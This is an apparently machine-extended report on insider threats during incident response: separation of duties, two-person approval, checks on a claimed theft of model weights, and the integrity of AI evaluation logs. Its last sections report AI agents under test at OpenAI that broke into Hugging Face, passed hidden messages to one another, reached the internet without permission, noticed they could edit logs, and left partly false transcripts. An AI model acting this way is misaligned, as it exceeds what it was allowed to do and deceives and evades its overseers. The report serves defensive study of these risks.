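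The table below is a proposed division of seven duties, based on the cases rather than on any standard. Each column is a role, which normally holds one duty. "No" means the person in that role must not also hold the duty in that row, and a company's name refers to the case that shows why. "May" means one person can hold both duties if staff are short.

| Duty | Incident lead | Administrators | Evidence custodian | Negotiator | Payment approvers | Investigators | General counsel |
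|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command | Holds | May | No: Uber | May | No: Uber | May | No: Uber |
| Containment | May | Holds | No: Ubiquiti | May | May | No: Ubiquiti | May |
| Evidence custody | No: Uber | No: Ubiquiti | Holds | No: Oxford Biomedica | No | No | No |
| Contact with the attacker | May | May | No: Oxford Biomedica | Holds | No: DigitalMint | May | May |
| Payment approval | No: Uber | May | No | No: DigitalMint | Holds | May | No: Uber |
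| Attribution | May | No: Ubiquiti | No | May | May | Holds | May |
| Disclosure | No: Uber | May | No | May | No: Uber | May | Holds |

Sharp's position at Ubiquiti shows why an administrator who helps contain an attack should not keep the logs or judge who was responsible. Administrators can still answer the investigators' questions. The ByteDance case supports the same rule if Tian's former colleagues are right that he attended the meetings held to find the fault.

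A negotiator who kept the only copy of the correspondence could alter it more easily than Liles altered the ransom demand at Oxford Biomedica. The custodian should save each message directly from the mail server or the attackers' site, not from copies the negotiator forwards.

Barring the negotiator from approving payments would achieve little by itself, since Martino did not need that power to betray DigitalMint's clients. The negotiator also has to stay out of the discussion in which the approvers set the payment limit.

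The table separates command, payment approval and disclosure because Sullivan's office at Uber was involved in all three. People who have approved an embarrassing payment may also want to keep it secret. If Kalanick approved the $100,000, as the defence says, he was badly placed to decide whether to tell the FTC. A custodian outside Sullivan's office could also have shown the response log to the general counsel.

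A company with 30 employees may not have seven people to spare, but these rules require only four. The incident lead can also handle containment and talk to the attacker. The general counsel can decide on disclosure and, with outside help, on attribution. A director approves any payment, and the custodian keeps the evidence. Three people are too few because command, payment approval, disclosure and evidence custody must each go to a different person. With four people, the lead still has a lot of power, so a company that can find a fifth should probably make that person the negotiator.

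Some of the four can come from outside the company. A law firm can stand in for a general counsel, and a specialist storage firm can act as custodian. An outside custodian is particularly useful because it has no administrative access to the company's systems, so its staff would find it hard to commit the theft they keep records of.

Outside help also has drawbacks. The company has to sign the contract and start sending the logs before an incident, and the logs may contain customers' personal data. An outside firm has insiders too, as DigitalMint's clients discovered. A dishonest or careless custodian can still leak or lose the evidence.

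### Checking for conflicts before someone joins

A few routine questions would have singled out Sharp, along with Ubiquiti's other cloud administrators. Before anyone joins a response, the person assembling the team could ask:

- Did this person administer an affected system, or have access to the credentials that the attacker used?
- Does their account appear in the logs shortly before or after the attacker's activity?
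- Would a particular finding cost them their job, or contradict something they have told a regulator?
- If they come from another firm, how does it charge, and will it contact or pay the attackers?

The custodian should answer the question about logs, because a guilty candidate would lie. The other questions need only a short conversation and a look at the list of administrators, if the organisation keeps that list up to date.

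Sullivan would have failed this check because of his recent testimony to the FTC. Liles would probably have passed, because on the day of the break-in he had not yet done anything wrong. Martino would have passed too, as long as he kept quiet about the private chat.

A check at the start can find people who already have a conflict, but it misses anyone who decides to exploit the incident after it begins. The custodian should repeat the log search every day or two and include the responders' own activity. At Oxford Biomedica, that search might have found someone opening a director's mailbox dozens of times a day.

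People who fail the check need not be excluded, since they are often the ones who know the system best. NIST allows people without the required access to do maintenance work if authorised and technically competent staff supervise them. An administrator with a conflict could work in a similar way, explaining the system and suggesting commands while a colleague from another team decides whether to type them. This ties up two people, and the colleague may not know enough to spot a harmful command, but the colleague does witness everything the administrator proposes.

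The rule should apply automatically to everyone who administers a breached system, so that nobody takes it as an accusation. Giving all responders temporary access also helps. NIST suggests single-use or very short-lived credentials for vendors and consultants who need access at short notice. If employees who join a response receive the same kind, their extra access expires unless somebody renews it.

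### What a second approver is worth

Suppose a company has 20 administrators and each has a 1 per cent chance of being dishonest, independently of the others. These figures are illustrative, as nobody knows the true rate. The chance that all 20 are honest is 0.99^20, or 81.8 per cent, which leaves an 18.2 per cent chance that at least one is dishonest. If any administrator can delete the logs alone, this is also the chance that the company has somebody both willing and able to do it.

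If each of 20 administrators independently has a 1 per cent chance of being dishonest, the chance that at least one is dishonest is 18.2 per cent. If deletion requires two people, a saboteur needs a dishonest partner. The chance of exactly one dishonest administrator is 20 × 0.01 × 0.99¹⁹, or 16.5 per cent, which leaves a 1.7 per cent chance of two or more. The two-person rule therefore reduces the risk by a factor of about eleven. The benefit may be greater, because two dishonest administrators would also have to find each other.

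But the calculation holds only if administrators are dishonest independently of one another, and a dishonest administrator can try to recruit a colleague. If each colleague has a one in ten chance of agreeing, asking one roughly doubles the risk, to 3.3 per cent, and asking up to three raises it to 6.2 per cent. Few would ask three, because anyone who refuses may also report the approach.

Colleagues also share managers, grievances and opportunities, so two-person authorisation is weakest at the companies that most need it. Suppose the rate is 0.5 per cent at nine companies out of ten and 5.5 per cent at the tenth, where the staff are furious about their pay. The average is still 1 per cent, but the chance that a company has at least two dishonest administrators doubles to 3.4 per cent. At the tenth company it is about 30 per cent.

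The independence assumption clearly failed at DigitalMint, where two negotiators, Martino and Martin, were attacking companies together in the same year.

An honest but careless approver can do as much harm as a corrupt one. If honest colleagues approve one bad request in five without checking it, a lone dishonest administrator has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding on the first attempt, and this alone adds 3.3 percentage points to the risk.

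| Assumption | Chance that a harmful deletion can go through |
|---|---|
| One administrator can act alone | 18.2% |
| Two must approve, and dishonesty is independent | 1.7% |
| Two must approve, and a lone dishonest administrator tries to recruit one colleague | 3.3% |
| Two must approve, and dishonesty varies between companies | 3.4% |
| Two must approve, and honest colleagues pass one bad request in five | 5.0% |
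| Two must approve, and a lone dishonest administrator tries to recruit up to three colleagues | 6.2% |

All of these risks are still far below 18.2 per cent, so the two-person rule is worth having even if people apply it badly. But if honest colleagues approved every request without reading it, the risk would return to 18.2 per cent and the company would wrongly believe it was safer.

Choosing the approver at random, as Clark and Wilson suggested, makes collusion harder. If exactly two of the 20 are dishonest, a request from one has a 1 in 19 chance of reaching the other. The requester would need 13 attempts for an even chance of success, and honest colleagues would probably have begun to ask questions by then. This works only if the company records every request, including those refused or withdrawn.

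Carelessness is harder to deal with, because people who approve dozens of requests a day stop reading them. An organisation can limit the rule to a few dangerous actions and require approvers to write down what they checked. It can also occasionally send them a false request that they should refuse. The results would let it measure the rate of careless approval, which is assumed here to be one in five.

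A simpler way to reduce the risk is to let fewer people delete logs. If only five administrators can do so, the chance that at least one is dishonest falls from 18.2 to 4.9 per cent, even without a second approval. If two of the five must approve each deletion, the chance that there are enough dishonest administrators to delete logs falls to about 0.1 per cent. A regular review of who has administrative access, such as the one Tarleton requires, is an easy way to shorten the list.

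### When there is no time for a second approval

A small group of approvers is harder to reach at night. Suppose three are on call and each answers 90 per cent of the time. The chance that nobody answers is 0.1 per cent, but the chance that fewer than two answer is 2.8 per cent. With five on call, the latter falls below 0.05 per cent.

Waiting for approval gives intruders more time, even when both approvers answer. The intruders in Nevada had a 20-minute head start when staff noticed the outage, and a responder who then spent 15 minutes looking for an approver would have extended it to 35 minutes.

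This drawback is mostly avoidable, because urgent steps are usually easy to undo. If a responder disconnects a healthy machine or suspends the wrong account, somebody can reverse it within the hour. A responder should be free to take such steps alone, subject to review afterwards. Wiping a server, deleting logs and paying a ransom are hard or impossible to reverse, and they can usually wait for a second person.

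Some steps may do permanent harm even though they are easy to reverse, such as disconnecting a hospital's patient monitors for ten minutes. A dishonest responder could also disconnect the log server under the pretext of containing the attack, leaving a permanent gap in the evidence. Two people should approve any step that interrupts the flow of logs to the custodian, even if reconnecting is easy.

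Nelson and colleagues suggest ways to save time without having to trust one person in the moment. An organisation can set its security software to quarantine an infected machine automatically, and authorise its internet provider in advance to block certain attacks. They also suggest considering how long each containment measure should last, from an emergency workaround that must be removed within hours to a permanent fix. If every measure has an end date, somebody has to look at it again, and a reviewer can then ask why a responder took it.

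Some emergencies require a responder to bypass the access rules. NIST provides for an "audited override", which people in specified roles can use under specified conditions, such as a threat to life or to an organisation's critical functions. The system records each use. The user's name should go straight to the custodian, and someone who took no part in the response should review the override the next day.

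In a staged attack, however, the insider plans the emergency. Rhyne chose the Saturday after Thanksgiving to lock out his company's administrators. If an emergency allows one person to delete logs or send money, an insider can create one to obtain those powers. The override should therefore cover containment and recovery but not evidence or payments.

NIST is more permissive about evidence. It says organisations do not need a second person's approval to move or delete audit records when they must act immediately to protect public safety or the environment. This could happen, for example, if a full disk stops a safety system from working. But moving the records to another disk would also fix that, so the exception could reasonably cover moving records but not deleting them.

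Reviewing decisions afterward works well for containment because a bad decision usually does limited damage and the custodian has a record of it. It also discourages misconduct by responders who know somebody will read that record. But a later review cannot recover a bitcoin payment, and it may come too late if somebody has already wiped a server.

### Investigating a responder

When a conflict check or the custodian's logs eventually point to a member of the response team, a separate group of three or four people should investigate. A lawyer should lead the group, which should include somebody from human resources and a forensic examiner who does not report to the suspect or the suspect's manager. The rest of the response team should not investigate, because they share a chat channel with the suspect and some of them may be friends.

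The lawyer must also be independent. At Uber, the lawyer working on the response reported to Sullivan. If the suspect is a senior executive or works in the legal department, the group should consist of outsiders and report to a board committee.

Nelson and colleagues recommend telling human resources when malicious insider activity "has occurred". It seems better to involve one person from that department as soon as an employee is suspected, since the first decisions may do the employee the most harm. The group should tell nobody else in the department, because each additional person makes a leak more likely.

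The group should first have the custodian copy the relevant logs and the suspect's files without telling the response team. It should question the suspect last, because a guilty suspect may wipe the evidence, as Liles tried to do.

The group has to decide whether to leave the suspect's access in place. NIST advises organisations to disable the accounts of people who pose a significant risk within a set period of discovering it. It describes them as people for whom there is "reliable evidence" that they intend harm, or that an adversary will do harm through them. A single suspicious login would not meet that standard, but one combined with unexplained changes to the logs might. NIST adds that system administrators, lawyers, human resources managers and the officials who authorise the system need to coordinate closely.

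If the evidence is weaker, the group can monitor the suspect for a while. Session auditing can record a user's keystrokes, file transfers and visits to websites, and NIST gives suspicion of a specific person as an example of when to use it. Because it is intrusive, organisations should consult lawyers, privacy officials and civil liberties officials first.

Watching a suspect on the response team is risky, though, because they already have a lot of access and may learn of the inquiry at any moment. Nelson and colleagues warn that in a similar practice, diverting an intruder into a closed environment to gather evidence, the delay can be dangerous because the intruder may gain more access or break into other systems. They recommend discussing the practice with the legal department beforehand.

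One compromise is to reduce the suspect's access without revealing why. The organisation can move several responders to other work together, as part of an ordinary shift change, and let their temporary credentials expire. This costs an innocent suspect very little and gives a guilty one less warning. It works only if the organisation changes shifts regularly, because otherwise the move will look strange.

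Most suspects will probably be innocent. Suppose a search of the logs flags 80 per cent of dishonest administrators and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest ones. Among the same 20 administrators, it would on average flag 0.16 dishonest people and 0.99 honest ones, so about six out of every seven people flagged would be innocent. An honest administrator can be flagged, for instance, because being on call during an outage put their account in the logs at the wrong time.

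An organisation should make it easy to open an inquiry and hard to suspend anyone. The group should look for evidence that an outsider used the suspect's account as carefully as it looks for evidence of guilt, and one member should be assigned to argue that an outsider did. If the organisation suspends someone, it should keep paying them, and the custodian should let their lawyer see the relevant logs. The response team's records also need protection, since Nelson and colleagues point out that these records may name users who are only suspected of acting improperly.

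The group should also put its conclusion in writing, even though lawyers are usually reluctant to do so. Colleagues will have noticed a two-week absence, and an employee who returns without a written conclusion cannot show that the inquiry cleared them.

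## Responding to a claimed theft of model weights

When an anonymous message claims to hold an AI developer's model weights, the people best able to check the claim are usually the engineers who could have taken the weights. There seems to be no public case of an insider staging such a theft, so the example below is hypothetical, but weights have leaked in other ways. In March 2023, somebody put Meta's LLaMA model on a file-sharing network soon after Meta began giving the weights to approved researchers. In January 2024, the French developer Mistral blamed the leak of an older model on an employee of one of its customers.

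### Who can reach the weights

Most people who use an AI model never handle its weights. They send text to the developer's servers, which use the weights to run the model and return an answer. But several groups of staff do handle the weights.

Training engineers save the weights to storage as checkpoints. Inference engineers load the finished weights onto the servers that run the model for users. Infrastructure engineers manage the storage, the networks and often the encryption keys. Security staff rarely need the weights, but some control who can access them. Security staff may also copy the weights if they copy a compromised server's disk as evidence.

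Some of the people with access to a model's weights may work for other companies. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft among the places where the company offered its Claude models. Those companies' staff presumably maintain some of the machines that run the models.

Someone can gain unauthorized use of a model without being able to copy its weights. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential for sending requests to a model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they used the key to reach models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. Nobody took any weights, and Anthropic blocked this access the day it found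 out.

A developer can cancel an API key but not a stolen copy of the weights, which runs on anyone's hardware without contacting the developer. Filters on the developer's servers no longer apply, and the thief can train the model a little further to stop it refusing dangerous requests. In May 2025 Anthropic acknowledged that its tests of resistance to misuse might be impossible to pass if the weights got out, because safeguards are probably easy to remove.

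A developer that pays a ransom for stolen weights gets only a promise of deletion, which it can't check, whereas a ransomware victim can at least test the decryption key. People kept sharing LLaMA after Meta asked websites to take down copies.

### Which insiders the developers plan for

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND, gave developers a common scale of five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop. The third level is the first meant to stop insiders, and it also covers criminal gangs. The top two are meant to stop operations by capable states. RAND also advised developers to keep weights on fewer systems and let fewer people access them.

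Developers have since used the scale to set targets. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommends the second level for models that could help with weapons or cyberattacks, and the third or fourth for models that could speed up or automate AI research. Under RAND's definitions, the second level might not require protecting a model from Google's own engineers, even if the model could help build a weapon.

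Anthropic is more explicit about the insiders it does not expect to stop. ASL-3, its standard for protecting the weights of its more capable models, excludes "sophisticated insiders". The company defines them by their access, not their skill, as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The exclusion covers most of the people who could copy the weights from inside, including a responder who can ask for access during an incident.

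Until 14 May 2025, the policy explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to Anthropic's version history (2026), which calls the change a minor revision. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) records that the company put the standard into practice the same month, when it released Claude Opus 4. In the February 2026 report, the company said the 
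policy leaves out the insiders it excludes because stopping them would take security investments beyond what it had achieved.

Some of Anthropic's controls would still hinder an insider. A second employee has to approve access to the weights, network limits slow large transfers out of sensitive environments, and technical restrictions prevent anyone from saving weights to storage outside the company's perimeter. Other controls, such as hardware login keys and the rejection of requests from unapproved locations, are mainly useful against an outsider with a stolen password, since an engineer on an approved laptop passes those checks routinely. The details may have changed since, because Anthropic published another risk report in August, reviewed in ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

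The value of the second approval depends on how carefully the approver checks the request. Anthropic uses a similar check, in which employees review many of its coding model's commands before they run. The company found this review weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant, probably because nearly every command is harmless and people stop paying attention. Approvers may take requests for the weights more seriously, since these should be rarer.

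Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, considers insiders with "maximal levels of access", including the chief executive. It recommends that developers prevent even these people from using AI to cause a catastrophe once models can automate AI research. The recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following it alone.

Anthropic (2026) plans to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for concerning behaviour by insiders. Its target dates are 1 January 2027 for the records and 1 July 2027 for a broader effort to harden its systems against theft of model weights. Anthropic's policy describes such targets as public goals, not firm commitments.

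OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 28 May, is less specific. It lists encryption, approval by more than one person and detailed logging among the protections for unreleased weights. The company also screens and trains employees and contractors and monitors its systems for unusual activity. The framework does not say which insiders these measures should be able to stop.

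OpenAI's main safety document, the *Preparedness Framework*, requires safeguards during development for any model that reaches its "Critical" capability level, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). An earlier critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had asked the company to name the attackers it planned to resist and suggested that even staff should find it very hard to download weights.

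Anthropic's exclusion is easy to criticise because the company published it, but OpenAI's silence is not evidence that its weights are safer from its own engineers. The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed, should reduce this vagueness because it calls for developers to define the attackers their security must withstand, including insiders. OpenAI's document is the public summary of its framework under the code, so the full version may go further.

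### What a developer has to report

The EU code also treats weight theft as a serious incident in its own right. Signatories agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including exfiltration of weights (copying them out without permission), within five days of learning of them.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, in effect since January 2026, is much narrower on this point. Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and must alert an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But stealing weights counts as such an incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If an extortionist copied a developer's best model and never ran it, the developer would not have to report the theft under that heading.

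New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The legislature's 2025 text covered any theft of weights that provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, though later amendments brought the law closer to California's. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a definition of a critical safety incident that lists the exfiltration of weights separately from any harm that follows.

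All these rules are awkward to apply to an anonymous claim, because the developer doesn't yet know whether anything has happened. OpenAI's procedure is to assess first whether an event is a safety incident, then to investigate, and to consider as part of its response whether the law requires a report. That order is sensible, but it gives whoever makes the first assessment much the same power that Sullivan had at Uber, since a team embarrassed by a real theft could dismiss the claim as a hoax.

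### Thefts of AI secrets that reached court

The best-known prosecution is of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. Prosecutors said he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account, starting in May 2022, while working with two Chinese technology companies. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The secrets concerned Google's AI chips and the software that runs its computing clusters, not model weights.

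Anthony Levandowski, who had worked on Google's self-driving cars, pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret and received 18 months in prison in 2020. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

Neither case was a staged attack. Both men took material they could use elsewhere, and someone who wants to use a secret without being noticed has no reason to announce the theft. However, according to the indictment, Ding had a colleague scan his badge at a Google building while he was in China, so that he appeared to be at work. Camera footage, such as investigators had of Rhyne, can expose this trick.

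An engineer who takes weights to a rival might still have a motive to fake an external attack. If the rival later released a suspiciously similar model, investigators would look first at people who had changed jobs, but they might blame an outsider if the company had received a ransom note months earlier.

### A demand arrives

Suppose three employees of an AI developer receive the same anonymous email. The sender claims to have a full copy of an unreleased 1-terabyte model and wants $5 million in bitcoin within a week. The sender has attached a small fragment of a file, and an engineer confirms that it matches the company's own copy.

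The match shows that the sender, or someone who supplied the sender, has been able to read part of the weights. It does not show that the sender has the other 99.9 per cent of the file. An outsider who broke into the storage or an inference engineer could have sent the fragment. If both could supply it equally easily, the match does not change the odds between them.

Sample answers from the model would be even weaker proof. The contractors in the April incident could have produced answers from Mythos Preview without holding its weights. The developer can search its own logs for the same answer. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) describes a prototype the company built to check whether outputs came from a particular set of weights. The prototype is meant to detect tampering with a model, but similar records could also help show that an extortionist had only used the developer's own service.

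The developer can find out how much of the file the sender holds by asking questions the sender can't predict. For each question, it picks a short stretch of the file at random, adds a new random number, and asks for the hash of the two together. Only someone who can read that stretch can calculate the answer. The random number stops the sender from preparing hashes in advance and deleting the file. The check also doesn't require anyone to email more of the weights.

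A sender with half the file would answer ten such questions correctly about one time in 1,000. A sender with 90 per cent of it would answer ten correctly 35 per cent of the time, but 50 correctly only 0.5 per cent of the time. After 50 correct answers, the developer can be fairly sure that the sender can read nearly all of the weights.

However, an employee could calculate every answer at work from the company's own copy, without having taken anything. The test shows that someone can read the file, but not where they are reading it. This makes a theft of weights unusually easy to stage. Sharp, by contrast, had to steal Ubiquiti's code before he could pose as an outside attacker.

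The developer can check for this by suspending all nonessential access to the stored weights before it sends the questions, and logging any access that remains. Machines already running the model can usually continue, because they have loaded the weights into memory. If the answers arrive just after somebody has opened the relevant parts of the file, the sender is probably an insider, or an intruder who still has access to the company's systems. If the answers arrive and nobody has opened the file, a separate copy probably exists.

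An employee with a copy of the weights at home would pass the test just as a foreign gang would. Even if the test works perfectly, it shows only whether another copy exists, and investigators still have to find out who made it.

### Which records could settle it

Copying one terabyte of weights over a network takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second, but about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed inside a data centre. Limits on outgoing traffic like Anthropic's give a developer longer to notice a transfer. They also help afterwards, because they cap how much anyone could have taken.

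For example, if somebody switched off the network logs for two hours and all outgoing traffic was capped at 100 megabits per second, at most 90 gigabytes could have left in the gap. That is less than a tenth of the weights file, so a full copy couldn't have left during the gap alone.

A patient thief could stay well below the cap. Copying 1 terabyte over a month takes only about 3 megabits per second, less than many people use to stream a film. An alert based on speed would miss this, so the developer needs to add up how much each account and machine has sent over several weeks. A thief can also store each weight less precisely, which lowers the model's quality somewhat but might shrink the file to a quarter of its size and cut the transfer to under six hours at 100 megabits per second.

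To confirm that the weights were copied to an outside system, investigators would look for a read of the whole weight file followed by a transfer of about the same size to an unfamiliar address. The read alone is weak evidence, because inference machines read the whole file every time they start. Logs from the service that issues decryption keys can show which machine requested the key for the weights, and approval records should show who requested access, who approved it and the reason given.

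Refuting the claim is harder. If the secure environment has sent out less than 100 gigabytes since the model was created, a full copy of a model larger than that can't have left over the network. This reasoning works only if the logs cover every route and go back far enough, and if nobody under suspicion could have edited them. A cloud company's own record of outgoing traffic, often kept for billing, is useful because insiders at the AI developer can't easily edit it. PayPal's records were useful against Sharp for the same reason.

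Network logs also would not show that somebody had carried a disk out of the building. A fast portable drive could hold the whole model and fill up in about 17 minutes. Investigators would need the data centre's disk inventories, repair records and camera footage. In October 2026 Anthropic added physical data-centre security to its list of goals, as it builds and runs more of its own facilities.

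A file read logged under an engineer's name may also have been made by an AI agent, because engineers increasingly let agents run commands through their accounts. The agent may have misunderstood its task or followed instructions an outsider had planted. In February 2026 an automated supervisor checked at least 10 per cent of the coding model's edits and commands for more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's employees, so a record of what an agent did and why might exist but could easily be missing.

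In 2024 Anthropic planned to place decoy model weights on its systems to detect intruders. If the fragment in the ransom email came from a decoy, the sender would have mistaken it for real weights, which points away from the few employees who knew it was fake. A developer could also store a slightly different copy of the real weights at each site, so that investigators could trace a leaked fragment to one site and narrow the search to people with access to it.

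### Who decides what

The general division of duties for an incident applies here too, but a claim about weights raises some particular decisions.

| Decision | Who makes it | What that person should not do |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to suspend access to the weights | Incident lead | Interrupt the flow of logs without a second approval |
| Which records to preserve, and who may read them | Evidence custodian | Judge who was responsible |
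| How to word messages to the sender | Negotiator | Learn who is under suspicion, or how much the company would pay |
| Whether an outside copy exists, and who made it | Investigators without access to the weights | Administer the storage or its logs |
| Whether to pay | Two directors | Run the response or decide what to disclose |
| Whether to tell regulators, police and customers | General counsel | Approve a payment |

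The directors should be sceptical about paying because they can't verify deletion. If the sender is an employee, the company may also be paying for the deletion of a copy that never existed. The general counsel should not wait for investigators to identify the sender, because stolen weights are equally dangerous whoever took them and the European deadline is only five days.

The hardest role to fill is investigator. Judging whether a fragment is genuine requires knowing how the company splits and stores its files, and telling a suspicious read from a routine one requires knowing how inference machines behave when they restart. People learn these things by working with the weights every day, so the company's experts are also possible suspects. Excluding all of them could leave investigators who mistake a routine restart for a theft.

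The developer can reduce its dependence on them by preparing in advance. When it finishes training a model, two engineers from different teams could generate a few hundred of the random questions with their answers and give them, sealed, to the evidence custodian. The negotiator could then test an extortionist without anyone having to open the weights. The engineers should not keep copies, since anyone with the answers could pass the test without the weights. While nobody is under suspicion, the developer could also write down what a normal restart looks like in the logs.

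Investigators can put questions that nobody foresaw to one expert from training and one from inference, separately, and compare their answers. Neither expert needs to know which log entry prompted the question. Both could still make the same mistake or be working together, but a lone saboteur would have to mislead the investigators without knowing what the other expert had told them.

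## Evaluation logs at AI developers: who holds them and how changes are detected

An evaluation log is often the only full record of what a model did during a test. If somebody alters it, the developer may have nothing to compare it with, whereas a developer whose model weights are copied still has the originals. An insider who can edit the log can change what managers, outside reviewers and regulators believe about the model.

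Developers also need evaluation logs when a test goes wrong. In July 2026, AI agents (models that run commands and use software by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI took a week to work out that the agents were its own.

### What the log contains and who can change it

An evaluation log contains the questions, answers and scores, and usually the model's version and settings. For a test of an agent, it also includes a transcript of the instructions, the model's written reasoning (its "chain of thought"), every command it issued and the output it received.

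After the attack, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed about 1,300 of these transcripts. Many ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). A million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words, so a reviewer is unlikely to notice a missing paragraph just by reading.

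The testing software writes the log automatically, but several people can usually change it afterwards. The researchers who ran the test often control the folder that holds it, and storage administrators can access every folder. Security staff who wipe a compromised machine also delete any logs kept on it. An agent may also be able to change a log stored on the machine where it is working. METR found that some of OpenAI's agents realised they could edit or delete logs on their own machines, but correctly concluded that those were not the records that counted.

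A developer's safety policy can delay a release if a model scores too high on a dangerous skill, so an employee who has worked on the model for months might want to delete that run, repeat the test and keep the lower score. An employee might also want to hide a leak, such as test answers getting into the training data and making the scores meaningless. Or the log might record the employee's own misconduct, as Ubiquiti's logs did before Sharp cut their retention period to one day. There seems to be no public case of an employee falsifying an AI developer's evaluation log for any of these reasons.

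### How the two companies identified the attacker

The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. On 16 July the company announced that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company had a log of more than 17,000 events and had informed law enforcement, but did not know which model the attacker had used.

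OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual account activity on its own research systems. At first nobody at OpenAI connected the alert with Hugging Face.

They made the connection on 20 July. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, responders had preserved files from an account on an outside storage service ("Organization 1" in the report) and found Hugging Face credentials among them. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. It had also found the same account, and the name of an OpenAI server, in its investigation. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had driven the attack while it was testing their hacking skills.

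Accounts differ slightly on the timing. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, which relays Reuters reporting, says that OpenAI employees found clues in internal logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July and that the companies did not communicate until about 20 July. The latter claim probably means that they did not discuss the cause until then, since OpenAI's message of 17 July was a customer's enquiry.

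In its first announcement, OpenAI also said that its security team discovered the "anomalous activity internally". According to the later technical report, the alert concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, six days after Hugging Face had cut them off. From the announcement alone, a reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had caught the attack on Hugging Face by itself.

The matching credentials were only moderately strong evidence, because two attackers could have stolen the same password. The server name was stronger evidence, but an outsider who had broken into OpenAI could have launched the attack from that server. These records and the shared storage account made it very likely that the attack had come through OpenAI's systems. They were persuasive because each company had found its half of the match separately and could not have edited the other's records.

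They did not show whether an agent or a person had given the commands. OpenAI held the best evidence on that question, the transcripts in which the agents reasoned about the attack as they carried it out.

| Record | Who held it first | What it helped to establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face's platform logs | Hugging Face | Which systems the attacker reached | Could not identify the person or agent behind a server |
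| Agent logs on an outside machine | The machine's operator; Hugging Face recovered some | The order of about 17,600 actions | The agents controlled the machine |
| Files in the outside storage account | The storage service; OpenAI preserved copies | That the attacker had Hugging Face's credentials | The agents could write to the account |
| Files left in public repositories | Hugging Face; a security company made copies | What the agents were working on | Covered less than nine hours |
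| Agents' messages to one another | OpenAI | How the agents coordinated | OpenAI copied them after agents had gained administrator access |
| Transcripts | OpenAI | That agents gave the commands, and why | Some were incomplete or partly false |

Hugging Face recovered logs from an outside machine the agents had taken over and matched them with its own, according to its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which Schneier quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). An intruder who had falsified one set of logs would have had to falsify the other to match.

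The security company in the table was neither a victim nor a suspect. According to SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a sponsored post, the company's monitoring service had automatically listed 544 files from two public repositories and retrieved 510 of them. The files covered about 8 per cent of the attack's 108 hours, but OpenAI could not have altered these copies.

Hugging Face first tried to analyze its log of the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the request because the log was full of attack commands. It then ran a freely downloadable model on its own machines. Hugging Face did not name the commercial providers. If OpenAI was one of them, Hugging Face had tried to send evidence of the attack to the company whose agents carried it out.

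### The evidence OpenAI lost in early July

OpenAI could have recognised the problem earlier. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The leaders who handled a related outage on 5 July did not know about the messages or understand their significance.

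During that response, the security team rebuilt the affected server. This cleared the agents' messages, which were the most readable evidence, before anyone in charge knew what they were. Some records must have survived elsewhere, because OpenAI could later date the first message to 17:06 UTC on 12 May.

OpenAI describes the loss of evidence as a side effect, and nothing suggests otherwise, but a dishonest responder could have destroyed it in the same way. If the evidence custodian had copied the server first, the order in which people learned things would have mattered much less.

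OpenAI has since promised more sensors, more automated monitoring of agents' reasoning, and clearer rules on who may pause work or approve resuming it. These changes should help OpenAI notice such behaviour and stop it sooner, but they do not by themselves prevent the people who run a test from changing its log.

### What METR and Redwood received

OpenAI allowed two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, to work in its offices for six days between 29 July and 16 August. They received about 1,300 transcripts and the contents of the agents' main message board, which held about 1.2 million entries that made up more than 70,000 messages and files. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

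The outside investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for data. They also could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had made unavailable to its own researchers too. This was less access than METR had recommended. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that in July METR had called for outside investigators to be able to run the models, read complete records and interview staff.

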